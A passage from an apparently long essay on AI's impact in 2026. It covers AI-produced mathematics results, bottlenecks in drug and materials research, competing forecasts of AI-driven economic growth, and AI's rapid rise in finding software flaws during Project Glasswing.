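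This pace may not last, because AI is using up a stock of open problems that mathematicians built up over more than a century. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned that people are mining good problems "in a non-renewable fashion". He also fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas, because even a rumour can now prompt others to use AI on a problem before the original project is finished. The number of problems being solved could therefore fall even as AI keeps getting better at mathematics.

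### Exotic spheres

In six papers dated December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is about four-dimensional spheres. Specifying a position on such a sphere takes four numbers, whereas the surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere because two numbers, such as latitude and longitude, are enough.

Topologists treat two spaces as the same if they can match up their points continuously, without tearing. A stricter standard requires the matching to be smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the equation y = x³. Going from x to y is smooth. Going from y back to x means taking a cube root, whose graph is vertical at zero, so this direction is continuous but not smooth.

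The conjecture was that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. OpenAI's model constructed "exotic" spheres for which no smooth matching exists. Nobody can try every possible matching, so a proof has to use an invariant, a quantity that is always the same for two spaces that match smoothly, and show that it differs between the exotic sphere and the ordinary one.

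Much of the work behind the result had already been done by mathematicians. The model produced two proofs, and one of them uses "lasagna modules", an invariant that Kim Morrison and two colleagues had defined a few years earlier. Morrison (2026) writes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that this proof follows a programme Morrison had helped to develop. The other proof comes with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean proof establishes that one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers go further and argue that there are infinitely many.

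OpenAI's October results similarly drew on human work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding the same trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. A model trained on work from nearly every field can apply a technique from one specialty to another, even when specialists in the two rarely read each other's papers.

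### Faster algorithms with no practical use yet

Another result from October concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and for decades nobody had found a substantially faster one. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, present a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. They also reduce the time to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points from about n³ steps to about n^2.9995.

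No user would notice the difference the new 3SUM method makes. For a list of a million numbers, it saves about 1 percent of the steps, and its overheads would probably outweigh that saving. The list would need about 10^376 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, for the method to halve the work.

The result matters because computer scientists had assumed that no such improvement was possible, and used this assumption to explain why many other problems seemed hard. For example, they had shown that a much faster way to compare branching structures, such as those of RNA molecules, would also give a much faster way to find shortest routes. Similar arguments connect many problems, and some show how to turn a fast solution to one problem into a fast solution to another, so the new algorithm led to faster algorithms for many other problems.

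An Anthropic employee asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic designs that relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, writing 16 million tokens (words and word fragments) with no human input. Its algorithm modifies a 1982 method for multiplying tables of numbers by skipping the steps that contribute only to unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. After Anthropic shared the algorithm with them in September, they simplified and strengthened it and worked out further consequences. A model then checked the main results in Lean.

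A negligible improvement can be the start of a large one. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. One of them was a method for computing the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, in very slightly fewer than the usual n log n steps. By late November, OpenAI had proved that about n√(log n) steps are enough in the standard model of such calculations, and that no method can do better. For a million data points, that is four or five times fewer steps than the usual method needs, ignoring overheads.

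Aaronson also has no doubt that some of the ideas in the 372 papers would prove useful once the relevant mathematicians understood them, but this can take a long time. Mathematicians had studied elliptic curves for generations before cryptographers proposed using them in 1985. The curves now help protect much of the internet's traffic.

### Elliptic curves: three steps up a ladder

Elliptic curves also provide an example of more ordinary progress. The equation y² = x³ − 2 defines one such curve and has the solution x = 3, y = 5. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at another solution, this one in fractions, and lines through known solutions give more. This curve has rank 1 because a single starting point generates all the others. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on. Nobody knows whether there is a highest possible rank.

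The record rank for an elliptic curve rose to at least 29 in 2024, a step that Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* notes took mathematicians 18 years. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude then beat the record in days, finding curves of rank at least 30 and 31. In October 2026, the mathematicians Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32 (theHigherGeometer, 2026).

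Three steps in a few months is fast, but the searches used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, and they left open whether the ranks have an upper limit. AI made that technique more productive here without supplying the kind of new idea that would settle the question.

### Why checking matters

Anyone with a computer can easily check the rank-32 curve by putting the 32 points listed in Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) into its equation and testing whether they are independent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes the search for such curves in a set of open problems chosen so that a program can check any proposed solution.

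Long proofs used to be much harder to check. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. It had errors, and the corrected version ran to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a computer check confirmed it in November 2026.

Such checks take far less work now that AI can translate ordinary proofs into formal ones. In September a swarm of Anthropic's agents did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the company needed 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that fills tens of thousands of pages and that no one person had fully understood. Axiom reported 96 minor errors in 47 of the proof's published papers.

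A success rate of one in ten is good enough because checking proofs takes little effort. OpenAI could try thousands of problems because a wrong proof wastes little beyond the computing time and the effort of rejecting it. People still have to do some of the checking, because only 42 percent of the October results came with complete Lean proofs, and Lean can't check whether someone has translated the original question correctly.

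Easy checking has already had practical consequences in cryptography. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher for 60 hours, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For example, if a key should take 2^128 steps to break, halving its strength from 128 bits to 64 makes it about 18 billion billion times easier to break. The work cost about $100,000.

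HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. No one had deployed it, so the attack endangered no real messages. An AI system can now find a flaw in days, but a replacement still needs years of review before people have reason to trust it.

### Fields that need experiments

Carollo and colleagues think AI is already speeding up research in general. They give three examples: a solution to a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow, AI tools that help program better AI, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Only AlphaFold comes from an experimental science, and the paper they cite for it is from 2021.

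AlphaFold's developers also had plenty of correct answers to train it on and test it against, because biologists had spent about fifty years working out the shapes of some 170,000 proteins in the laboratory. Few other questions in biology have as many known answers.

In physics, too, the results of 2026 were largely mathematical. Anthropic's models completed a very difficult calculation in quantum field theory, the theory of elementary particles. According to a post on the blog feed Planet Musings, this was a significant achievement that surprised experts, but it was also "in a sense" a mathematics problem and gave no fundamental new insight into physics. The fluid-flow result fell well short of an understanding of turbulence, despite early rumours, according to the same post. Aircraft designers still have to simulate or measure how air behaves around a new wing.

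**Drugs.** A new medicine typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and about nine in ten of the candidates that enter human trials fail. Suppose that a drug needs four years of laboratory research, seven years of trials and one year of review. The table shows what AI could change:

| | Years to approval | Approved drugs per 100 that enter trials |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 12 | 10 |
| Laboratory research ten times faster | 8.4 | 10 |
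| Twice as many candidates succeed | 12 | 20 |
| Both | 8.4 | 20 |

A tenfold speed-up in the laboratory makes the whole process of developing a medicine only 1.4 times faster. Choosing better candidate drugs could help more, because the same trials would then produce twice as many medicines. But it takes years of trials to find out whether AI's candidates are better.

AI can speed up the design of a drug, but testing the drug still takes years. One example is rentosertib, which treats a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for further testing in about 18 months. It published the results of a trial with 71 patients in 2025, about six years after the project began. After 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fallen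 by an average of 20 in those on a placebo. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 people, so only a larger trial can establish how well the drug works.

**Materials.** In 2023 Google DeepMind predicted 380,000 stable new crystals, far more than chemists could make. That year a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that none of the materials was new. The robots did the physical work quickly, but the software that identified the products made mistakes that took people months to find.

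The best-known evidence that AI speeds up commercial materials research has also been discredited. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44 percent more materials with AI. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the author had been a student, said it had no confidence in the data.

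In November 2025 the American company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, over eleven months at a BMW factory in South Carolina. OpenAI's 372 results took a similar total time, at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each. But a data center can run those computations in parallel and finish in an afternoon, whereas a company that wants to test robots faster has to build more of them.

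Factories also need very high reliability. A robot that handles 60 parts an hour with a 98 percent success rate fails more than once an hour, and someone has to clear each fault. Better AI can reduce the failures, but the machines still have to be affordable and safe to work beside. According to the International Federation of Robotics, about 4.7 million industrial robots were in use in 2024, 9 percent more than the year before. At that rate the number doubles every eight years.

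### How much of technology resembles mathematics?

In mathematics, checking a result takes little effort, the work has no physical steps, and nobody has to approve a theorem before others use it. Much of software shares these advantages, as do chip layout and the search for flaws in code or encryption. Most other technology lacks at least one of them. About two-thirds of American spending on research and development goes to what the National Science Foundation calls experimental development, meaning work on new or improved products and processes. Some of this is software, but much of the rest involves a prototype, a trial or a production line.

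Good theory can make a physical field more like mathematics. The builders of the Hiroshima bomb trusted its design without a full test, and chip designers simulate a circuit many times before anyone manufactures it. In such fields, AI could do much of the work before anyone builds anything. This is far harder in medicine, because nobody can reliably calculate whether a new molecule will damage the liver. Researchers also have knowledge that they rarely write down. The mathematician Antonio Auffinger, who has spent years talking to biologists, writes in *Open problems, open mathematics* (Auffinger, 2026) that their intuition for setting up an experiment "feels like witchcraft".

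Trials and approvals can go faster, though, when governments want them to. Drawing on decades of earlier research, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020. Testing and production took another eleven months, so even an instant design would have brought the vaccine forward by less than a week. But eleven months was exceptionally fast for a new vaccine. Governments had paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccine worked, companies overlapped the stages of their trials, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. None of the time saved on trials and approval came from AI.

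## Two forecasts: a century in a decade, or change over decades

In 2026 AI sped up mathematics enormously but drug development hardly at all. Two forecasts from the spring of 2025 differ mainly on whether the rest of technology will resemble mathematics or drug development. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI "normal technology", expect its effects to take decades, as those of electricity did.

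### The case for a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from how slowly human research effort grows. Bloom and colleagues estimate that it grew by an average of 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2015. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a round figure of 4 percent, at which effort doubles about every 18 years.

AI's research effort, measured by how many human researchers it could replace, grows much faster. In early 2025 developers were multiplying the computing power used for training by 4.5 each year and tripling the efficiency of training algorithms, a combined gain of more than tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that, as a result, a model of a given ability needs only about a tenth as much computing power to run as it did the year before. Companies were also multiplying the number of chips they run models on by 2.5 each year. Together these trends would let them run 25 times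 as many AI researchers each year as the year before.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI effort would grow 600 times faster than human effort, because 2,400 percent a year is 600 times 4 percent. The ratio is smaller when measured by doubling times, since AI effort would double every 2.6 months, about 80 times as often as human effort.

Rapid growth from a tiny base changes little, so the argument also depends on AI taking over nearly all the thinking that researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this likely within two decades and possible within one. They have less support for this premise than for the growth rates, because they rely mainly on test scores and METR's time horizons. They acknowledge that real researchers also have to choose between research directions and wait days for results. In November 2026 the best public models still couldn't do Epoch AI's research work to the standard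 it expects of its staff.

From that point, AI effort grows fivefold a year in their conservative scenario. Companies can no longer increase the computing power for training, but effort still grows because algorithms get 2.5 times better each year and the number of chips running models doubles. After ten years, effort has grown about ten-million-fold. In the aggressive scenario, which includes a feedback loop in AI research, effort grows 25-fold a year.

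Technological progress doesn't speed up in proportion to research effort. Bloom and colleagues found that the effective number of researchers had risen about twentyfold since 1930 while technology kept improving at roughly the same rate, so each researcher now contributes far less to growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse model this by applying the research-returns equation, used earlier for AI software, to the whole economy. They set a, the benefit of extra effort, at 0.75, and b, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, at 2.4. With these values, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.7 times faster, but doubling the level of technology makes further progress more than five times harder.

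With these values, 4 percent more research effort a year improves technology by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 percent a year. A century in a decade means ten times that pace for ten years. The effort it requires follows in three steps:

1. To make progress ten times faster at once, research effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5.
2. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort has to grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4. Over ten years that is another factor of 29.
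3. Multiplying the two gives about 620.

MacAskill and Moorhouse round this to 600. If effort grows smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to rise further to make up for the slower early years. They estimate that it would need to roughly double each year, and an exact solution of the equation gives growth of 2.2 times a year. In their conservative scenario, effort grows five times a year, well above the required rate, and they calculate that this would bring more than 300 years of progress in the decade.

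### Which assumption matters most

The table shows how changing one assumption affects the result. The figures come from solving the equation exactly, which gives 280 years for the conservative scenario.

| Assumption | Years of progress in the decade |
|---|---|
| Conservative scenario: AI effort grows 5 times a year | 280 |
| AI effort grows 25 times a year | 660 |
| AI effort grows 2.2 times a year | 100 |
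| Extra researchers help less (a is 0.5, with b adjusted to fit past growth) | 220 |
| Physical work and equipment make up 30% of research input and don't grow | 170 |
| Every tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the pace | 70 |
| A fifth of the work can't go any faster | 50 at most |

*All rows except the second and third use fivefold growth.*

The growth rate of AI effort has surprisingly little effect on the forecast. If effort grows 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, less than 0.1 percent as much is available at the end of the decade, but the forecast is still a century of progress. The forecast depends most on how well extra thinking can replace experiments, equipment and waiting.

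MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the assumption behind the 70-year figure in a footnote. They calculate that technological progress would end up about 13 times as fast as today and concede that the case "no longer seems clear". But progress would reach that pace only at the end of the decade. Its average over the decade would be about seven times today's pace, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

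They answer the objection that research needs physical work by arguing that researchers with unlimited help could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the best possible experiments, reanalyse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. They add that companies would have good reason to buy more laboratory equipment. These answers are plausible even for drugs, though the changes they describe wouldn't shorten human trials.

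MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computing and simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine did not advance. This is less convincing, because the average depends on how much each field matters to the economy, and the surge in mathematics in 2026 had no visible effect on productivity. They acknowledge that when an industry becomes much more productive, people may spend less on its output, and it then counts for less in the total.

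AI researchers are divided about how soon after human-level AI technological progress would become ten times faster. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave this a 20 percent chance of happening within two years and an 80 percent chance within thirty. These answers had hardly changed since 2016, although researchers had come to expect human-level AI sooner. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart.

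### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025 and restated its argument that September in their newsletter of the same name. They argue that AI benefits or harms people only when someone puts it to use, and that most of what slows adoption lies outside the models. They don't expect the models to stop improving.

Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for a World Bank conference, divides the route from the laboratory to the economy into four stages:

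| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Trials of how much the tool helps | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the tools, and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

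Progress at one stage doesn't automatically speed up the next. A model can pass the bar exam, for example, but practicing law is different from answering exam questions.

Developers of products for risky tasks also have to learn from real-world use. Narayanan's example is the self-driving car, which took decades. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to give 95 percent confidence that it was safer. A thousand cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need six years. Ten thousand cars would need about seven months, but a regulator who wants evidence of safety first will hesitate to allow that many. A better model can crash less often, but the fleet would still have to drive as many miles to show that it was safer than human drivers.

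In medicine, the law also slows adoption. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but many used it for tasks like transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor think that malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices keep doctors from handing over riskier decisions.

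They add that AI won't necessarily make society better off even where people adopt it fully. If lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write twice as many motions, each side works harder to keep up with the other and nobody gets a better verdict. They see a similar arms race in scientific research.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the pace. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that steam, electricity and personal computers each took decades because firms had to reorganise and build complementary equipment, and that AI will take decades for the same reasons. He recalls that enthusiasts made similar claims for the internet before the crash of 2000, and that the economists who doubted them were mostly right about the timing.

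Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business, expects generative AI to have its effects sooner because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that adding economic value with AI takes much more than easy access and use, and many firms have found it hard. The survey evidence supports both views, since workers took up generative AI quickly but most use it lightly.

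*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, questions their choice of precedents and compares AI with search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread over years, not decades. But smartphones and social media spread mostly after 2004, when American productivity growth had slowed, so they are also examples of fast adoption without a productivity boom. The reply concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It disagrees mainly about what comes later, when machines may be able to do any work that people can.

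A better objection is that capable AI could itself do the work of adoption. One of Hanson's readers suggested that AI might eventually redesign a firm's processes, but thought this was a long way off. OpenAI already sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere fit its models into their products. If AI agents could do that job, far more firms could get this help. AI could also supply some of the health-IT expertise that many American hospitals lacked when they adopted electronic records.

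A product change can also remove a barrier quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nearly a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on any given day. In August 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply.

AI can do less about obstacles that have nothing to do with expertise. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor use it as an example of an institution that is hard to reform. More engineering help would not by itself secure the money and political agreement needed for a new system. AI could therefore shorten the productivity lag a lot in an unregulated software firm, but much less in a hospital or an airport.

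Narayanan and Kapoor gave little space to recursive self-improvement because, they argue, a model can't overcome external limits by improving its own design. But they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

### The slowest essential task

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, gives a mathematical version of the argument that bottlenecks limit growth from AI. When machines make some tasks very cheap, those tasks become a smaller part of the economy, and growth depends more on the tasks machines haven't improved. American farming was one of the largest employers in 1900, but it became so productive that it now makes up less than 1 percent of output. In the same models, runaway growth is possible if machines take over every task, including research.

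Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, 50 to design and 50 to test. AI halves the design time every year. People do the testing and become 1 percent more productive each year.

| Year | Hours of design | Hours of testing | Output per hour (start = 100) | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 25 | 49.5 | 134 | 34% |
| 3 | 6.3 | 48.5 | 183 | 12% |
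| 5 | 1.6 | 47.6 | 204 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 45.3 | 221 | 1% |

AI improves just as fast in the tenth year as in the first, but by then there is almost no design time left to save. Output per hour has a little more than doubled, and it now grows only as fast as the human testers speed up. If AI also took over all the testing and halved testing time every year, output per hour would double every year for as long as AI kept improving.

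Jones and Tonetti built a model of the American economy on this principle in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), using data from the past 70 years. Every task in the model is essential, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. Software is about 2 percent of American output, so by this logic unlimited software would make the country only about 2 percent richer.

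According to a summary by Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, they find that automation accounts for about half of past growth, and that AI may eventually cause explosive growth, but only after a delay of around 75 years. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes another of their results, that output would be 4 percent higher by 2040. That would be less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, about a quarter of what computers added during their boom.

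Other assumptions in the same model give very different results. In its fastest scenario, where everything improves at the pace of Moore's law, economic growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects at least 30 percent by then and criticises Jones and Tonetti for assuming a fixed set of tasks. Firms can sometimes remove a bottleneck by making the task unnecessary. For instance, once each machine had its own motor, factories no longer had to maintain shafts and belts. But new medicines still have to be tested on people before they can be sold.

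The model is therefore more useful for showing what a growth explosion requires than for predicting when one will happen. Growth could stay close to normal even after 90 percent of tasks are automated, then change completely once the last few are. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only once AI has taken over the vast majority of these weak links. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly and will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era.

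Jones also warns that weak links could bring the dangers sooner while delaying the benefits. An economy needs all its essential parts to work, so an attacker has to break only one. AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might do little for growth, yet a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### What economists forecast

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts of American economic growth from economists, AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Respondents gave their overall forecast and then a forecast for a scenario of rapid AI progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and AI researchers can complete years of work in months or days.

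| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid scenario | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

*Median forecasts of yearly growth in US gross domestic product.*

On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. They gave 47 percent to a moderate one, in which AI could do almost any freelance software job that takes a person five days. Their overall growth forecast of 2.5 percent is still higher than eight of nine comparable forecasts from governments, banks and other institutions. A century of progress in a decade would require productivity to grow about 12.5 percent a year. Even in the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave only a 10 percent chance that growth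 in the late 2040s would exceed 7 percent.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economists' reasons include the decades-long lags of earlier technologies, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of power and chips. The lags are a good reason to expect little growth before 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s. By then AI would have been better than people at most tasks for more than 15 years, about as long as the lag between the first mass-market personal computers and the boom of the 1990s. Yet the economists expect the rapid scenario to add only about one percentage point to growth, as computers did. This may be partly because they also expect many people to stop working, which would lower output.

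Other economists' estimates differ even more. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's calculation that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, while Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can replace most human labour.

Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long run comes mostly from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how fast AI will improve. News of a better model will therefore not settle the argument, because economists who already assume a superhuman model still disagree about growth.

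### How the forecasts have fared

Most of these forecasts are about the long run, but they have some implications for the next few years:

| Forecaster | Expectation for 2027–2030 |
|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI can do many month-long tasks at some point between 2028 and 2031; the century in a decade begins later, once AI matches human researchers |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | The world in 2027 is "pretty much like the world in 2025" |
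| Hanson | AI has no noticeable effect on economic growth or on how many people work |
| Jones and Tonetti | AI adds a small fraction of a percentage point to yearly growth |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Growth averages 2.5 percent a year in 2025–29 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of AI capabilities now looks slightly cautious, at least for technical tasks that a computer can grade. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. A working month is about 170 hours, just under four doublings away. Models would reach that horizon in the spring of 2027 at METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or in 2028 at the older pace of seven months. MacAskill and Moorhouse also predicted that mathematics and computer science would speed up more than drug development, and they have. But Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this too, so it doesn't help decide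 between the forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about 2027 looks right so far for most employers, though mathematicians might disagree. Recent results make their more specific predictions less certain. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that no AI had won before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) describes a separate comparison in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots were statistically tied. That result is consistent with the prediction, but the professionals' lead shrank from 20 points in the spring of 2025 to 0.26 points by the summer of 2026.

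Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donors give up money, but often to causes they care about, so this is not a clean test of the prediction. The result still shows that trained people were much further from the limit of persuasion than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests.

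Hanson expected the AI stock market boom to end "soon". An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026 (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, December 2026). The fall fits Hanson's forecast about investors but is weak evidence about the technology, since the internet kept spreading after internet stocks crashed in 2000.

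The economists forecast average growth of 2.5 percent over five years, so it is too early to judge them. Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026) that business investment in AI contributed to the latest growth. One quarter lifted partly by an investment boom is weak evidence against their forecast.

The findings from Anthropic are the most serious challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2025 they wrote that AI developers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. A year later METR found that AI had probably helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. Faster progress inside one company makes the circumstances in which they said their thesis could fail more likely, though it doesn't refute a forecast about the whole economy.

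## Cyberattack and defence in 2026: a risk that moved faster than the response

In 2026 computer security became the clearest test so far of whether people can respond to AI as fast as it improves. In April Anthropic warned that AI had become dangerously good at attacking software. By autumn, authorities in Britain, Japan and the United States were reporting more attacks and linking many of them to AI.

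### Nine weeks' head start

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. According to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of severe flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

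Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. It offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model. The programme, called Project Glasswing, later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

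On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Eighteen days earlier, in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Defenders had a public head start of nine weeks before the release, less than the 90 days that security researchers conventionally give a developer to fix a single flaw before they publish it.

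### How far ahead was it?

An attacker has to find a flaw in a system and then build an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the system do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the two skills separately. It combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit building, and finds Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

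The gain in finding flaws was harder to establish. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI followed, the number of severe flaws found was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

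In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier more bluntly called it "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details behind its figures. Epoch AI's conclusion seems fairer to the evidence. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantage in this part of the work was raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious. That can save people a lot of time even if the model finds nothing an older one would have missed.

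*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also found a step up. But Quinn notes that AISI couldn't tell from its tests whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Less than eight months later, two models solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built, in which nobody had deliberately planted a flaw. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on December 1 by telling organisations to install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

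### Cheap to find, slow to fix

Installing a fix within hours matters because a flaw is most dangerous after attackers can exploit it and before users are protected. Suppose an attacker and a software company find the same flaw on the same day. The attacker has to build an exploit. The company has to write a fix, and its customers have to install it. With invented figures:

| | Exploit ready | Most users protected | Days of danger |
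|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Day 90 | Day 60 | 0 |
| AI helps the attacker | Day 10 | Day 60 | 50 |
| AI also halves the time for repair and installation | Day 10 | Day 30 | 20 |

In the last row, AI has made the defenders twice as fast, and their users are still worse off than before.

Finding flaws faster can also mean that each one waits longer to be fixed. A volunteer who can fix ten flaws a month can keep up with five reports a month. If AI raises that to fifty reports a month, 240 flaws will be waiting after six months, and the last one in the queue will take two years to reach.

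Project Glasswing quickly ran into this problem. The partners found more than 10,000 severe flaws in about a month, and several told Anthropic they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview found 23,019 possible flaws in them and rated 6,202 as severe. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the severe ones. Of those, about 91 percent were real, and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

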